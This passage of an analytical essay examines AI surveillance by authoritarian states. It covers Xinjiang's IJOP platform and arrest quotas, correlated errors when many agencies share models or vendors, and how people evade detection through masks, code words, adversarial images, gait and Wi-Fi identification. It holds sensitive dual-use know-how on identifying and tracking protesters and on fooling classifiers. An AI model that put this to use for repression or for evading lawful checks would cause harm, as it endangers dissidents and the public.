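The platform relied on a great deal of human work. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 police officers during the campaign, and since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch households. Human Rights Watch quotes an official lamenting that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

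These officials were also under surveillance. The app scored their performance and logged their location whenever they filed information, and during the campaign the authorities also detained officials they judged disloyal. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant, told Kang that he and dozens of others went to the home of a young policeman who had sent many people to the camps. The system had flagged the policeman, and Liu was too afraid to object to the arrest.

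Officers were told by their superiors that "computers cannot lie", according to Nureli Abliz, one of the engineers Kang interviewed. In February 2018 the IJOP flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss told her it must be a mistake, because he knew she was a good person. Then he found her name on the platform and told her she would end up in the camps. He could have acted as an independent check on a false alarm, but he deferred to the platform.

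Quotas had a similar effect. An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that officers first arrested people for spreading terrorist videos or funding a banned group. Later, every district had to meet an arrest quota, so officers picked up drunkards, street fighters and "people who are lazy", and called them extremists. Six other former officials and administrators also described arrest quotas to Kang.

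The same official also described the opposite behaviour. In the early days, anyone he and his colleagues marked as suspicious would be taken away, but later they rarely marked anybody. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, wait for him to say yes, and record that all was well. The official said they could never have finished the checks if they had done them seriously.

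An overloaded reviewer gives whatever answer is safe and quick, which isn't always the one the software suggests. In Xinjiang, that answer changed with the orders from above. In one period the records filled up with invented extremists, and in another with checks that nobody had made. Any model later trained on those records would be trained on what officials had found convenient to write.

### Failed prediction or convenient excuse?

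On one reading, the government wanted to prevent attacks and bought software that was supposed to predict them, but the software listed people for ordinary acts such as phoning their sisters. The platform's origins fit this reading. Officials planned it after the riots of 2009, and the crackdown followed a bombing at Urumqi's railway station in 2014. The engineers say officials believed the problem was a lack of data. Abliz also said officials thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to let one criminal go free, which is consistent with a government that wanted accuracy and would accept almost any harm to get it.

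On the other reading, the government had already decided to detain Uyghurs in huge numbers, and the platform supplied names and an excuse. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called such software "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf". The quotas are the best evidence for her view, because a quota sets how many people will be judged dangerous before anyone has investigated them. ICIJ noted later reports that police in some southern villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of the adults.

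Officials also targeted whole categories of people. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports that officials screened for people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, and found 1,535. *The Karakax List* analyses another leaked file, in which all 311 main entries concern people with a relative who had gone abroad and not come back. A database query can select people this way without any prediction.

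The excuse seems to have mattered most inside the system, to the officers who had to knock on people's doors. The bulletins were secret, and the government didn't acknowledge the camps until October 2018, yet officials still described flagged people in the bulletins as serious hidden dangers. Qabylqai recalled that because the IJOP had listed her name, her captors "didn't need to explain anything".

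The evidence favours the second reading on the main point. Political leaders decided that there would be mass detention, and the quotas helped to set its size. But the platform was more than an "excuse". It chose particular people from a large population, located most of them within days, and let each official treat the decision as someone else's. This also means that the IJOP was never fairly tested as a predictor. Its criteria give little reason to think it would have predicted well, but nobody with power over it seems to have kept the records needed to find out.

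It isn't clear that the platform failed the regime. The Chinese government told ICIJ's partners in 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. Even if that is true, locking up so many people might have had the same effect whoever the platform had flagged. Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued that the apparent randomness was useful because people who can't tell what is forbidden are always afraid.

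For most of the detention campaign, AI was no more than an aid, because police with quotas can arrest people without software. But human beings alone couldn't track the phones, cars and identity cards of an entire region on anything like the same scale.

### After the camps

Many of the guarded camps closed around 2019 and 2020, and coercion shifted towards prisons and forced labour. Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026 that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remained in prison and that mass surveillance continued. By late 2020 officials were also using IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose politically reliable workers for factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 showed that CETC had built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for about $43 million, but it was unclear how the police there used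 it.

Much less direct evidence is available about the platform today. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, mentions the IJOP in the present tense, but only in passing and without new evidence from inside it. It does show that the surveillance around the platform is being renewed. Under a 2024 contract, a vocational school in Xinjiang was to install 15 face-recognition devices that would send an alert, with a photograph, when a student broke curfew.

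Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, describe a later C4ADS study of more than 300,000 procurement records from Xinjiang and other regions on China's periphery, including 112,077 from Xinjiang between 2020 and 2025. The records still use terms such as "Untrustworthy Persons" and "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons". This is good evidence that the authorities still sort people into such groups, but procurement records don't show how officers now respond to a flag.

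Chinese researchers have worked on software closer to what Mulvenon described. From early 2024, Geedge Networks, which sells censorship equipment, and a state-linked laboratory studied how AI could identify people who might become political risks, according to a New York Times investigation of about 100,000 leaked documents. Chosun Online's *反逆者を識別…中国が「マイノリティーリポート」さながらの国家AI監視網を開発* (2026) summarised the investigation in Japanese. The system would combine phone records, VPN use, location and contacts with activists into a score. The documents show research and don't connect it to the IJOP.

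If the police adopted a learned score, they might find it harder to give reasons like those on the Aksu List. Human Rights Watch could show that Ms T's offence was four phone calls because someone had written a rule about foreign calls and someone else had typed in the result. A score built from thousands of small signals may not give her family or the officer handling her case any such reason.

The Xinjiang leaks record whom the platform flagged and whom officials detained between 2016 and 2019, in a place where the state could put a police post every few hundred metres. No leaked document gives the number of real plots, if there were any, that never set off an alert. The rate of false negatives is therefore unknown, possibly even to Beijing.

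## Correlated errors from shared models and vendors

CETC, the state company that built Xinjiang's surveillance platform, also built one for Yinchuan, the capital of another region. If the two platforms share code, a mistake in that code will affect both.

Errors are correlated when several systems or offices make them on the same cases at the same time. Suppose two programs score the same 1,000 people, and each gets 100 of them wrong. If their errors are independent, both programs will be wrong about roughly ten people. If they share a flaw, they may be wrong about the same 100. Each program is 90% accurate either way, so a ministry that tested them separately would not notice the difference.

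Researchers measure the overlap in several ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) counts a joint error only when every model gets the same case wrong. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance. For the two programs, that ratio is 1 if their errors are independent and 10 if they are identical. The correlation coefficient of their errors would be 0 if the errors were independent, 1 if they were identical, and 0.5 if the programs had 55 of their 100 errors in common.

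Correlated errors often come from a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, training data or vendor. If the shared error is a false negative, every district misses the same organiser. If it is a false positive, someone can get the same bad score in every town where he looks for work. A fault can also stop the software in every office that uses it.

### A hundred districts

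Suppose a country has 100 police districts, and its government can survive up to 30 of them failing in the same month. Each district has its own control system, which fails in 5% of months, independently of the others. On average, five districts fail each month. The chance that more than 30 fail in the same month is about one in ten quadrillion, so the government can ignore it.

If a government replaces the separate systems in its 100 districts with one shared system that fails in only 2% of months, the average number of failing districts drops from five to two. That average favors the change, but it doesn't show that the shared system fails in all 100 districts at once. The government now has a 2% chance of collapse every month, which means a 91% chance of at least one collapse over ten years.

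Buying from several vendors doesn't necessarily help. The last two rows of the table assume that each vendor's system fails in 2% of months, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Districts failing in an average month | Chance that more than 30 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems, each failing 5% of the time | 5 | about 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One shared system, failing 2% of the time | 2 | 2% |
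| Three vendors, with 33 or 34 districts each | 2 | 5.9% |
| Four vendors, with 25 districts each | 2 | 0.23% |

Using three vendors is riskier than using one, because a failure at any of the three can disrupt more than 30 districts. With four vendors, two would have to fail in the same month to disrupt that many. That protection disappears if all four rent their computers from the same cloud company.

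These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the districts depend on AI and that somebody is ready to exploit the failure. A government whose officers could work from paper for a month would be much less vulnerable.

### Better software, worse choices

A monoculture can do harm even if the shared system doesn't malfunction. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from a vendor that serves both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

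When two firms hire from the same pool using the same vendor's ranking, the firm that picks second gets the vendor's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would have had a separate assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the firms' own evaluators that each firm is better off using, whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, their hires are worse on average than if both had kept their evaluators. Neither firm takes into account that choosing more accurately leaves a weaker pool for its rival.

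A made-up police example shows how independent opinions help. Two teams can each investigate one name from a list that includes one strike organiser. An officer picks him 45% of the time, while the software ranks him first 50% of the time and second 15% of the time. If two officers choose independently, at least one of them picks him about 70% of the time. If the teams instead investigate the software's top two names, they find him only 65% of the time, even though the software is more accurate than either officer.

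The theorem shows that such an algorithm exists, not that most algorithms are like it. If the software were right 80% of the time, two teams using it would easily beat two officers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the loss in the theorem as modest and limited to particular conditions, and Raghavan helped prove the theorem. Police districts also differ from competing firms because a ministry can order half of them to use something else.

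### Same records, same victims

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. They trained models on German credit records and American census data to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. They compared models all trained on the same people's records with models each trained on the records of different people from the same population.

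Sharing the records generally made the models fail the same individuals more often. The models' error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, so the problem would not have shown up in accuracy figures alone. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups could miss the people whom every system got wrong.

The researchers expected the same result when systems shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, but their results were mixed. In one test, models judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces. Models trained from scratch on those photographs failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the shared model's much broader training kept it from learning quirks of the celebrity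 pictures. Among the adapted models, failures were most alike when developers had left the shared model unchanged, with both pictures and text.

Police forces that build their own software from the same data archive may make the same mistakes, while forces that buy the same model may make different ones if each retrains it thoroughly.

Cohen and colleagues explain why errors from shared data can be hard to overcome. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to some group, and several vendors train their models on the same random sample of 1,000 records. The sample has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group, in which case every model may misjudge its members while scoring well overall. With 5,000 records, the chance falls below 1%. Training several models on the same records can help when errors come from randomness in training, but it can't add people missing from the records.

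A police archive is worse than a random sample in this respect because it leaves out people who never came to police attention, and adding more records from the same archive won't include them.

### How alike language models err

A ministry might hope to avoid correlated errors by buying from different companies. The largest tests of this approach have used language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read posts and reports.

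In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. One dataset covered 71 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's DeepSeek, on 14,042 questions. Pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 openly available models on a harder test, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, but so were more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

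Kim and colleagues also used 20 models to rate résumés and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none, though some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job. Employers hired worst when they all used the same model and best when they used the newest model from each company, even though the newest models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models.

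Some of this agreement may only mean that certain questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of test questions, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they found that this correction can hide a real monoculture. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished, because a question that every model in the sample gets wrong looks difficult. The correlation returned as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that almost every model tends to choose certain wrong answers.

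If ten systems all miss the same organiser, the ruler is equally badly off whether the systems shared a flaw or the man was hard for any system to spot. The cause matters only when the ruler decides what to do next, because a new vendor will help only if the problem was a shared flaw.

Forecasting is closer to predicting dissent than answering exam questions is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The answers were already known, so he could compare the models' errors. The average correlation between them was 0.77. It was 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The usual formula for how many independent forecasters *k* correlated ones are worth is

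*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro's own estimate is 1.3.

That overstates what the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any special flaw. He says human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison with the models is rough.

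*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and a lower correlation of 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of a model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. When ten copies traded predictions with each other, they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. The gap is within the margin of error, but the other nine copies added very little.

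Most of the models in these studies are several generations old. Spiro used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2025, and the newest models in the résumé test date from 2024. Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models suggests that newer models may make even more similar errors, but the dispute over question difficulty makes that a weak prediction.

### Who supplies the police

How much this matters to a regime depends on how many of its offices share a supplier. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steven Feldstein found that Huawei alone supplied AI surveillance technology to at least 50 countries. Several companies also sell ready-made censorship software, so censors in different countries may have the same blind spots.

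The number of countries a company sells to doesn't show how much of any one country depends on it. For the 100-district example, we would need to know what share of a country's police districts use the same cameras, face-recognition software, cloud service or policing platform. Public evidence doesn't establish that share for China or any other authoritarian state. Xinjiang had one platform for the whole region. Elsewhere in China, local governments publish their own tenders, as the town of Zhangjiang did in 2023, so they may use different suppliers. Hiring is easier to study. Bommasani and colleagues cite the interview-software company HireVue's figure of 700 client companies, including over 30% of the 100 largest in the United States.

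The failures that offices have in common also depend on which layer they share. If they share face-recognition software, they may confuse the same two strangers. If they share a cloud service, they may all lose their records at the same time, even if each has its own software. Sharing a brand of camera exposes them to the same security flaws. In September 2021 the Chinese camera maker Hikvision published a fix for a flaw that let attackers take full control of many of its models without a password. Any city that used those models had the same flaw, whatever software it ran.

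A well-known example of a shared fault comes from outside policing. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines but enough to disrupt airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

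The hospitals and airlines shared only a piece of software that most of their staff had probably never heard of. A ministry could easily overlook a component like that when counting its main vendors. Sending the update to a few machines first, and waiting before sending it to the rest, would have prevented most of the damage. A police ministry could do the same with five districts. This wouldn't catch an error of judgement, such as a model that rates every strike organiser as harmless, because the computers would still be working.

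### The case for a single system

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. The most common worry is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it ranks low will never find work. They reply that the number of jobs stays the same, and that an applicant who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the first firm's choice has left the pool. Using many algorithms changes which people are left without a job but doesn't change how many.

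This reply depends on the number of places being fixed, which in policing happens only when there is a quota. Without a quota, police may act against everyone who scores above a threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds, more people would get offers if firms used different algorithms, but they consider this unrealistic in hiring because it would require more jobs. Nothing similar limits the number of travel bans.

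Their conclusion still partly holds for policing, for a different reason. A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, but one hostile agency can ruin a suspect's life. Suppose ten agencies scan the same city, and a flag from any of them leads to a travel ban. If they share a program with a 1% false-alarm rate, 1% of harmless people get a ban, compared with 9.6% if they use ten independent programs with the same rate. Wen is therefore safer if the agencies share a program, but if it wrongly flags him, all ten will flag him.

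Suppose any one of ten agencies can ban a person, and each agency's program misses 30% of the regime's real opponents. If all ten agencies use the same program, 30% of those opponents escape, whereas ten independent programs together miss almost nobody. Sharing a program therefore spares more innocent people but also misses more of those the regime considers guilty. If all ten agencies had to agree before banning anyone, independent programs would clear nearly every harmless person but catch only 3% of the targets.

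Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single system can combine many opinions. In their simulations of hiring, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did better than firms that each relied on their own. A ministry could do something similar by pooling independent models from its districts, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building so many models is practical. A pooled system would still stop everywhere if its computers stopped. But a single system is easier to correct, as in Xinjiang, where engineers could release hundreds of people rated high-risk by fixing one bug.

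One objection to monoculture is that a shared system may stop learning. In one simulation, people choose repeatedly between two options and always take whichever has done better so far. If everyone shares the same records, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option, and they never gather the evidence that would change their minds. Separate groups with separate records make this mistake less often overall. Police districts that all search where the same software sends them could get stuck in the same way. If the software ignores factory canteens, the police will not visit them or find out that strikes begin there.

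### Quotas and ideology

Human errors are correlated too. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Secret policemen had stronger reasons to make the same mistakes, since they read the same directives and feared the same superiors. In both the Soviet Union of 1937 and Xinjiang, arrest quotas pushed every district towards false accusations at once.

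A quota mainly fixes how many people the police arrest, so two districts can fill theirs with very different people. A shared model can also make every office choose the same person. Ideology comes closer to this than a quota does, because officers everywhere may be told to distrust priests or people with relatives abroad, but they still apply the instruction unevenly. Racial bias was also uneven in a study of American hiring that Bommasani and colleagues cite, where 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the bias in decisions about whom to interview.

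The leaders who set an arrest quota know about it and can cancel it once they decide there have been enough arrests, as the Soviet leaders did after about a year and a half. They may not know that their scoring software scores people with a certain make of phone too high, and the reports from different districts will seem to confirm each other. If three districts independently suspect a man, that is good evidence against him, but if all three use the same software, their reports provide no more evidence than one district's report would. An official who doesn't know what software the districts use can't tell whether their suspicions are independent.

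Software can also inherit human errors. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, human forecasters already overestimated much the same kinds of event as the models did. He had only five categories of question, so this is only suggestive. Still, a model trained on police files would probably reproduce the prejudices of the officers who wrote them, even in districts where officers had been less prejudiced.

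### From job applications to police lists

None of these studies tested a police system, so we can't use the hiring results or the benchmarks to estimate the correlation between two Chinese policing platforms. The studies' tasks also differ from policing because the researchers knew the right answers or had people rate the cases by hand.

These studies do support some narrower claims. Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes, and accuracy figures for each product don't show how far the mistakes overlap. Systems trained on the same records are a particular concern, whoever built them. The evidence is much weaker that sharing a vendor always makes errors more alike, or that police software has the same 0.77 correlation as Spiro's forecasters. Sharing itself creates the danger of a common outage, whatever these studies show.

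Researchers could directly measure how much the errors of different face recognition programs overlap. NIST already runs software from many vendors on the same photographs and knows who is in them, so it could count how often the leading programs confuse the same two people. Nobody can make that count for software that predicts dissent, for the same reason that nobody can measure its error rate.

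## How people evade automated detection

The errors described so far are unintentional, but people who know the state is watching them also try to evade its software by changing their appearance, wording or behaviour. When this works, it produces false negatives, the errors a regime has most trouble counting.

### Disguise, code and silence

Suppose Wen wants to hold another gathering outside the bus company's office. He could wear a mask, which changes what the camera records. He could call the gathering a birthday party in his messages, so that they don't match the patterns a filter learned from older protests. Or he could arrange everything in person and avoid the monitored channel.

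Human informers faced the same tactics. Fugitives wore disguises, conspirators used code names, and Soviet citizens kept political talk for their kitchens. But an informer at the depot could recognise Wen by his walk, or wonder why thirty mechanics were going to the same birthday party. A filter that looks for known phrases can't notice that something is odd, although a modern language model that reads the whole conversation might, without any retraining.

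People have long evaded surveillance by leaving monitored channels, but software has made this more conspicuous. Xinjiang's surveillance platform, for example, sent officers alerts to investigate people whose phones had gone "off-grid".

Only one form of evasion is really new. People can sometimes alter an image so that software misreads it but any person would still read it correctly. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example.

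### Why software misreads what people can read

An image classifier turns a picture into numbers and combines them into a score. A very simple one might add 5,000 pixel values and subtract another 5,000. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score would reduce it by 100. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 1. A person would see almost no difference in either picture, because he recognizes features such as a nose and eyebrows instead of adding up pixels.

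Modern classifiers are far more complicated, but many tiny changes to an image can still add up in a similar way. Much of the research involves altering digital files directly, which a person on the street can't do to a camera's picture. Light, distance and angle also change as the person walks, so laboratory results only partly carry over to the street.

An adversarial example made for one model often fools others, which researchers call transfer. One reason is that models trained for the same task tend to learn similar things. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two simple classifiers trained on different examples to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They gave similar weight to the same parts of the image, so they had similar weaknesses.

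Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that they could alter an image in about 25 independent directions and still fool a model, and that two different models shared a significant fraction of these directions. The models' decision boundaries, the lines where their answer changes, also lay close together. But in some cases, alterations that fooled one model did not fool another.

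Nobody has settled why an input made to fool one model can also fool another. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, lists several rival explanations and cites a study which found that models trained on a large collection of photographs did not have similar weights. The explanation drawn from handwritten digits, that models learn similar weights, may therefore not extend to faces. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also cautions that such inputs do not always fool other models.

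Buying from several vendors therefore gives a police force some protection against tricks, but less than it might expect, as with accidental errors. The evader is in a worse position, because he usually can't test a trick on the police's software and risks arrest if it fails. Transfer can also help the police. The 2024 survey cites work in which training on highly transferable adversarial examples made a model harder to fool.

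### How quickly software learned to see past masks

Masks are a cruder disguise, but they also make face recognition fail more often. In July 2020 NIST published a test of 89 face-recognition programs written before the Covid pandemic. Researchers drew masks digitally onto photographs and tested whether each program could match the masked face to an ordinary photograph of the same person. The best programs failed on about 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of masked ones. Many otherwise competent programs failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces.

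By November the agency had tested 65 newer programs. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported that some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. When masks covered around 70% of the face, the best programs now failed on 2.4% to 5% of faces, about as often as the best had failed on bare faces in mid-2017.

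Other vendors recovered more slowly. The median error rate fell by only about a quarter, and some programs that did well on bare faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones. A government that bought one of the weaker programs could therefore have kept failing to recognize many masked people after its rivals had software that could.

These tests were easier than street policing. The subjects mostly looked at the camera, the masks were digital drawings, and each program compared one face with one photograph instead of searching a database. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that sunglasses significantly reduced accuracy in such searches. Che, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *MGFace*, improved searches for masked people with software that detects the mask and then concentrates on the upper face. Their method identified more than 90% of people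 in a public test set with one underlying model and more than 80% with another. A mask still hides some people, but relying on one is a considerable risk.

### Missed, or seen and left alone

People can successfully defy a surveillance system because the software misses them, or because it finds them and the state does nothing useful with the result. Three well-known cases differ in which of these happened.

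During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, people used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to interfere with cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention these tactics but give no figures for how many people escaped identification. The government banned masks at gatherings that October, which suggests that it found them a nuisance. Cameras may often have failed to detect people, but enforcement did not depend on them. Police arrested more than 10,000 people over the protests, many of them on the spot, where officers needed no software.

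Some of China's White Paper protesters covered their faces in 2022, and their blank sheets got past the text filters. The protests reached 21 provinces and more than 200 campuses (Thornton, 2023, *The A4 Movement*). But police then used "faces, phones and informants" to identify many of the attendees (Deccan Herald, *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*).

Phones help explain why covering one's face was not enough. In DW's *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones*, a lawyer named Wang said police had summoned people in Beijing a day after they stopped briefly at a protest, even though they had not met any police there. She suspected that officers had looked up which phones were at the site, though she had no direct proof. The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China’s Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019) described a Chinese police system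 that tried to connect faces with phones seen at the same place and time, using cameras and phone scanners at the gates of an apartment complex in Zhengzhou.

The Chinese system therefore failed to detect the protest's message early, when detecting it might have prevented the gatherings. It later found many of the participants, because people who had disguised their faces and wording still carried phones.

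Iranian women who go out without a headscarf let the cameras see them instead of trying to evade detection. The Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women* reports that AI-enabled cameras watch major intersections, storefronts and university entrances, and that in 2023 hackers exposed Behnama, a video surveillance program with face recognition. According to The Independent, UN investigators reported face-recognition software at the gate of a Tehran university and drones over public places. Whether the authorities used face recognition during the 2022 protests remains disputed.

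Iran also relies on people. Its Nazer app lets police and vetted members of the public report the number plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman, along with the time and place. The system then texts the car's owner a warning. In the Alliance of Iranian Women's *Iran intensifies surveillance on women to enforce hijab law*, a woman who had received such a text said she didn't know who had reported her and that police never seemed to have proof.

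After a public outcry, Iran's authorities said they would suspend enforcement of a stricter hijab law, yet women reported that surveillance kept increasing. The main failure was therefore in enforcement. Nobody has published the share of unveiled women whom the system misses, but detecting more of them would not have solved the government's problem. When thousands of women break a rule openly, the state must either punish each woman it identifies or visibly leave her alone.

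### The man with the cardboard figure

Detection and enforcement both worked against Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner complaining about the charge. *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, describes how police found him.

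Officers monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of a protester on a public channel of Telegram, a messaging app. The posts did not name him, but police had identified him and his address by 26 August, three days after the protest. The next day they watched recordings from two underground stations. On 30 August they went to his home, did not find him there, and arrested him about an hour later at an underground station. He said officers told him that the face-recognition cameras had identified him. In September police also watched footage from a third station, where they had requested recordings from 22 cameras. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

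Russian law did not require police to record their use of face recognition, so Glukhin couldn't prove they had used it on him. The judges accepted that they had, because the government neither denied it nor offered another explanation for how police identified him so quickly. The judges ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

Police learned of Glukhin's demonstration from pictures on Telegram, and only then did they have a face to search for. If nobody had posted the pictures, the recordings of him might have stayed in storage with no reason for anyone to look. The case therefore doesn't show that the cameras could recognise a protest, or that they could identify someone trying to evade them, since Glukhin had not hidden his face.

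### Identification without a face

Someone who covers his face still shows his body shape and his gait, or way of walking. Liu, Chimitt and colleagues built a program called FarSight that recognises people by combining face, gait and body shape (*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, 2025). They tested it on videos filmed from drones and from up to a kilometre away, as part of a research programme funded by a US intelligence agency.

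In the hardest part of the test, faces were hidden, blurred or too small to use. The program searched a database of the 424 people in the videos and 675 others. At the threshold used, 1% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match. The table shows the share of people the program missed and an earlier version's result on the same test.

| What the software used | Missed by the earlier version | Missed by the 2025 version |
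|---|---|---|
| Face only | 88.8% | 82.5% |
| Gait only | 97.6% | 78.3% |
| Body shape only | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| All three | 91.1% | 69.3% |

At that threshold, the better version still misses more than two people in three. It does much better at producing a shortlist, with the right person among its top 20 candidates 91.0% of the time, up from 62.0%. That would greatly help a detective who has one suspect in a video and a day to check the list.

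That shortlist came from about 1,100 people, whereas a national database holds many millions. The test database also included recordings of those people walking, while most governments have only identity photographs of most citizens. In a separate NIST test with one frontal photograph per person, FarSight missed 32%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. *GaitFace* (2026), which presents a new collection of long-distance recordings, also found the task difficult for current methods.

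A Wi-Fi network can be used to identify people without a camera. A person walking through a room disturbs the radio signals between a router and the devices connected to it. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, recorded these disturbances for 197 volunteers and trained a model that identified the right person 99.5% of the time. To check that it wasn't just recognising something about each recording session, they also tested it on recordings of the empty room made between volunteers. It almost never matched these to the person who had just left or was about to enter.

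The volunteers didn't have to carry a phone, and ordinary equipment could collect the signals because they were unencrypted. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology warned that authoritarian states might use the method to observe protesters (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2025).

Identifying people from router signals is far from ready for police use. The volunteers wore similar clothing, chosen not to obscure their gait. The model could choose only among people it had trained on, and the researchers did not test it on strangers. When they trained it on signals from one position in the room and tested it on signals from another, accuracy usually fell below 5%. Police would need a recording of someone walking past the same router before they could identify that person there, though an office or a university could collect such recordings from its regular visitors.

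### Who gains over time

Evasion and detection follow each other in a cycle. Police install a detector, and people learn from arrests, rumours or leaks what sets it off. They change their appearance or habits, and the detector misses more of them. Once the police notice, a vendor collects examples of the new behaviour and retrains the software. The political scientist Molly Roberts calls this a cat-and-mouse game in Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Her colleague Jennifer Pan adds that AI will multiply the material censors must sort, so it isn't clear that automation makes their work cheaper overall.

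The evader's biggest advantage is that the police may not notice the evasion. Suppose a filter finds 90 messages about strikes in January and 30 in February. Workers may be happier, or they may still have sent 100 messages each month but learned to call a strike a birthday party, which cut the filter's hit rate from 90% to 30%. The filter's records look the same either way. Checking every alert would not reveal the difference, because the missed messages never triggered one. Self-censorship makes the problem worse by leaving the filter fewer examples to learn from.

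Face recognition vendors could recover from masks so quickly because everyone knew that people were wearing them, and NIST knew whose face was under each one. Developers could therefore measure how often their software missed a match and improve it. No comparable test exists for a code that thirty mechanics agreed on in private. Police can learn it if one of the mechanics tells them, or if they seize a phone and read the messages already knowing what happened.

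The regime's best advantage is that it can search old recordings again with newer software. A mask has to defeat the software police use on the day and every later version they run on the same footage. Unlike slang, the way a person walked past a camera can't be changed afterward. Newer software could make a large difference. On the same hard videos, the newer version of the recognition system FarSight would find 31 people in every 100, where its predecessor found nine.

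Retrospective search works only if the recordings still exist. Russian rules required the most heavily secured underground stations to keep recordings for at least thirty days, and video from hundreds of thousands of cameras is expensive to store for years. Text and phone records take up much less space, which helps explain how officials in Xinjiang could hold an overnight trip against a woman five years after she took it. If police have no reason to search a particular hour of footage, they must search all of it, and scanning everybody produces many false matches.

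Identifying strikers months later is too late to stop the strike, but it lets a regime punish them and frighten people who might join the next one. That is enough if the regime mainly wants deterrence, but not if it needs to prevent a crowd from forming.

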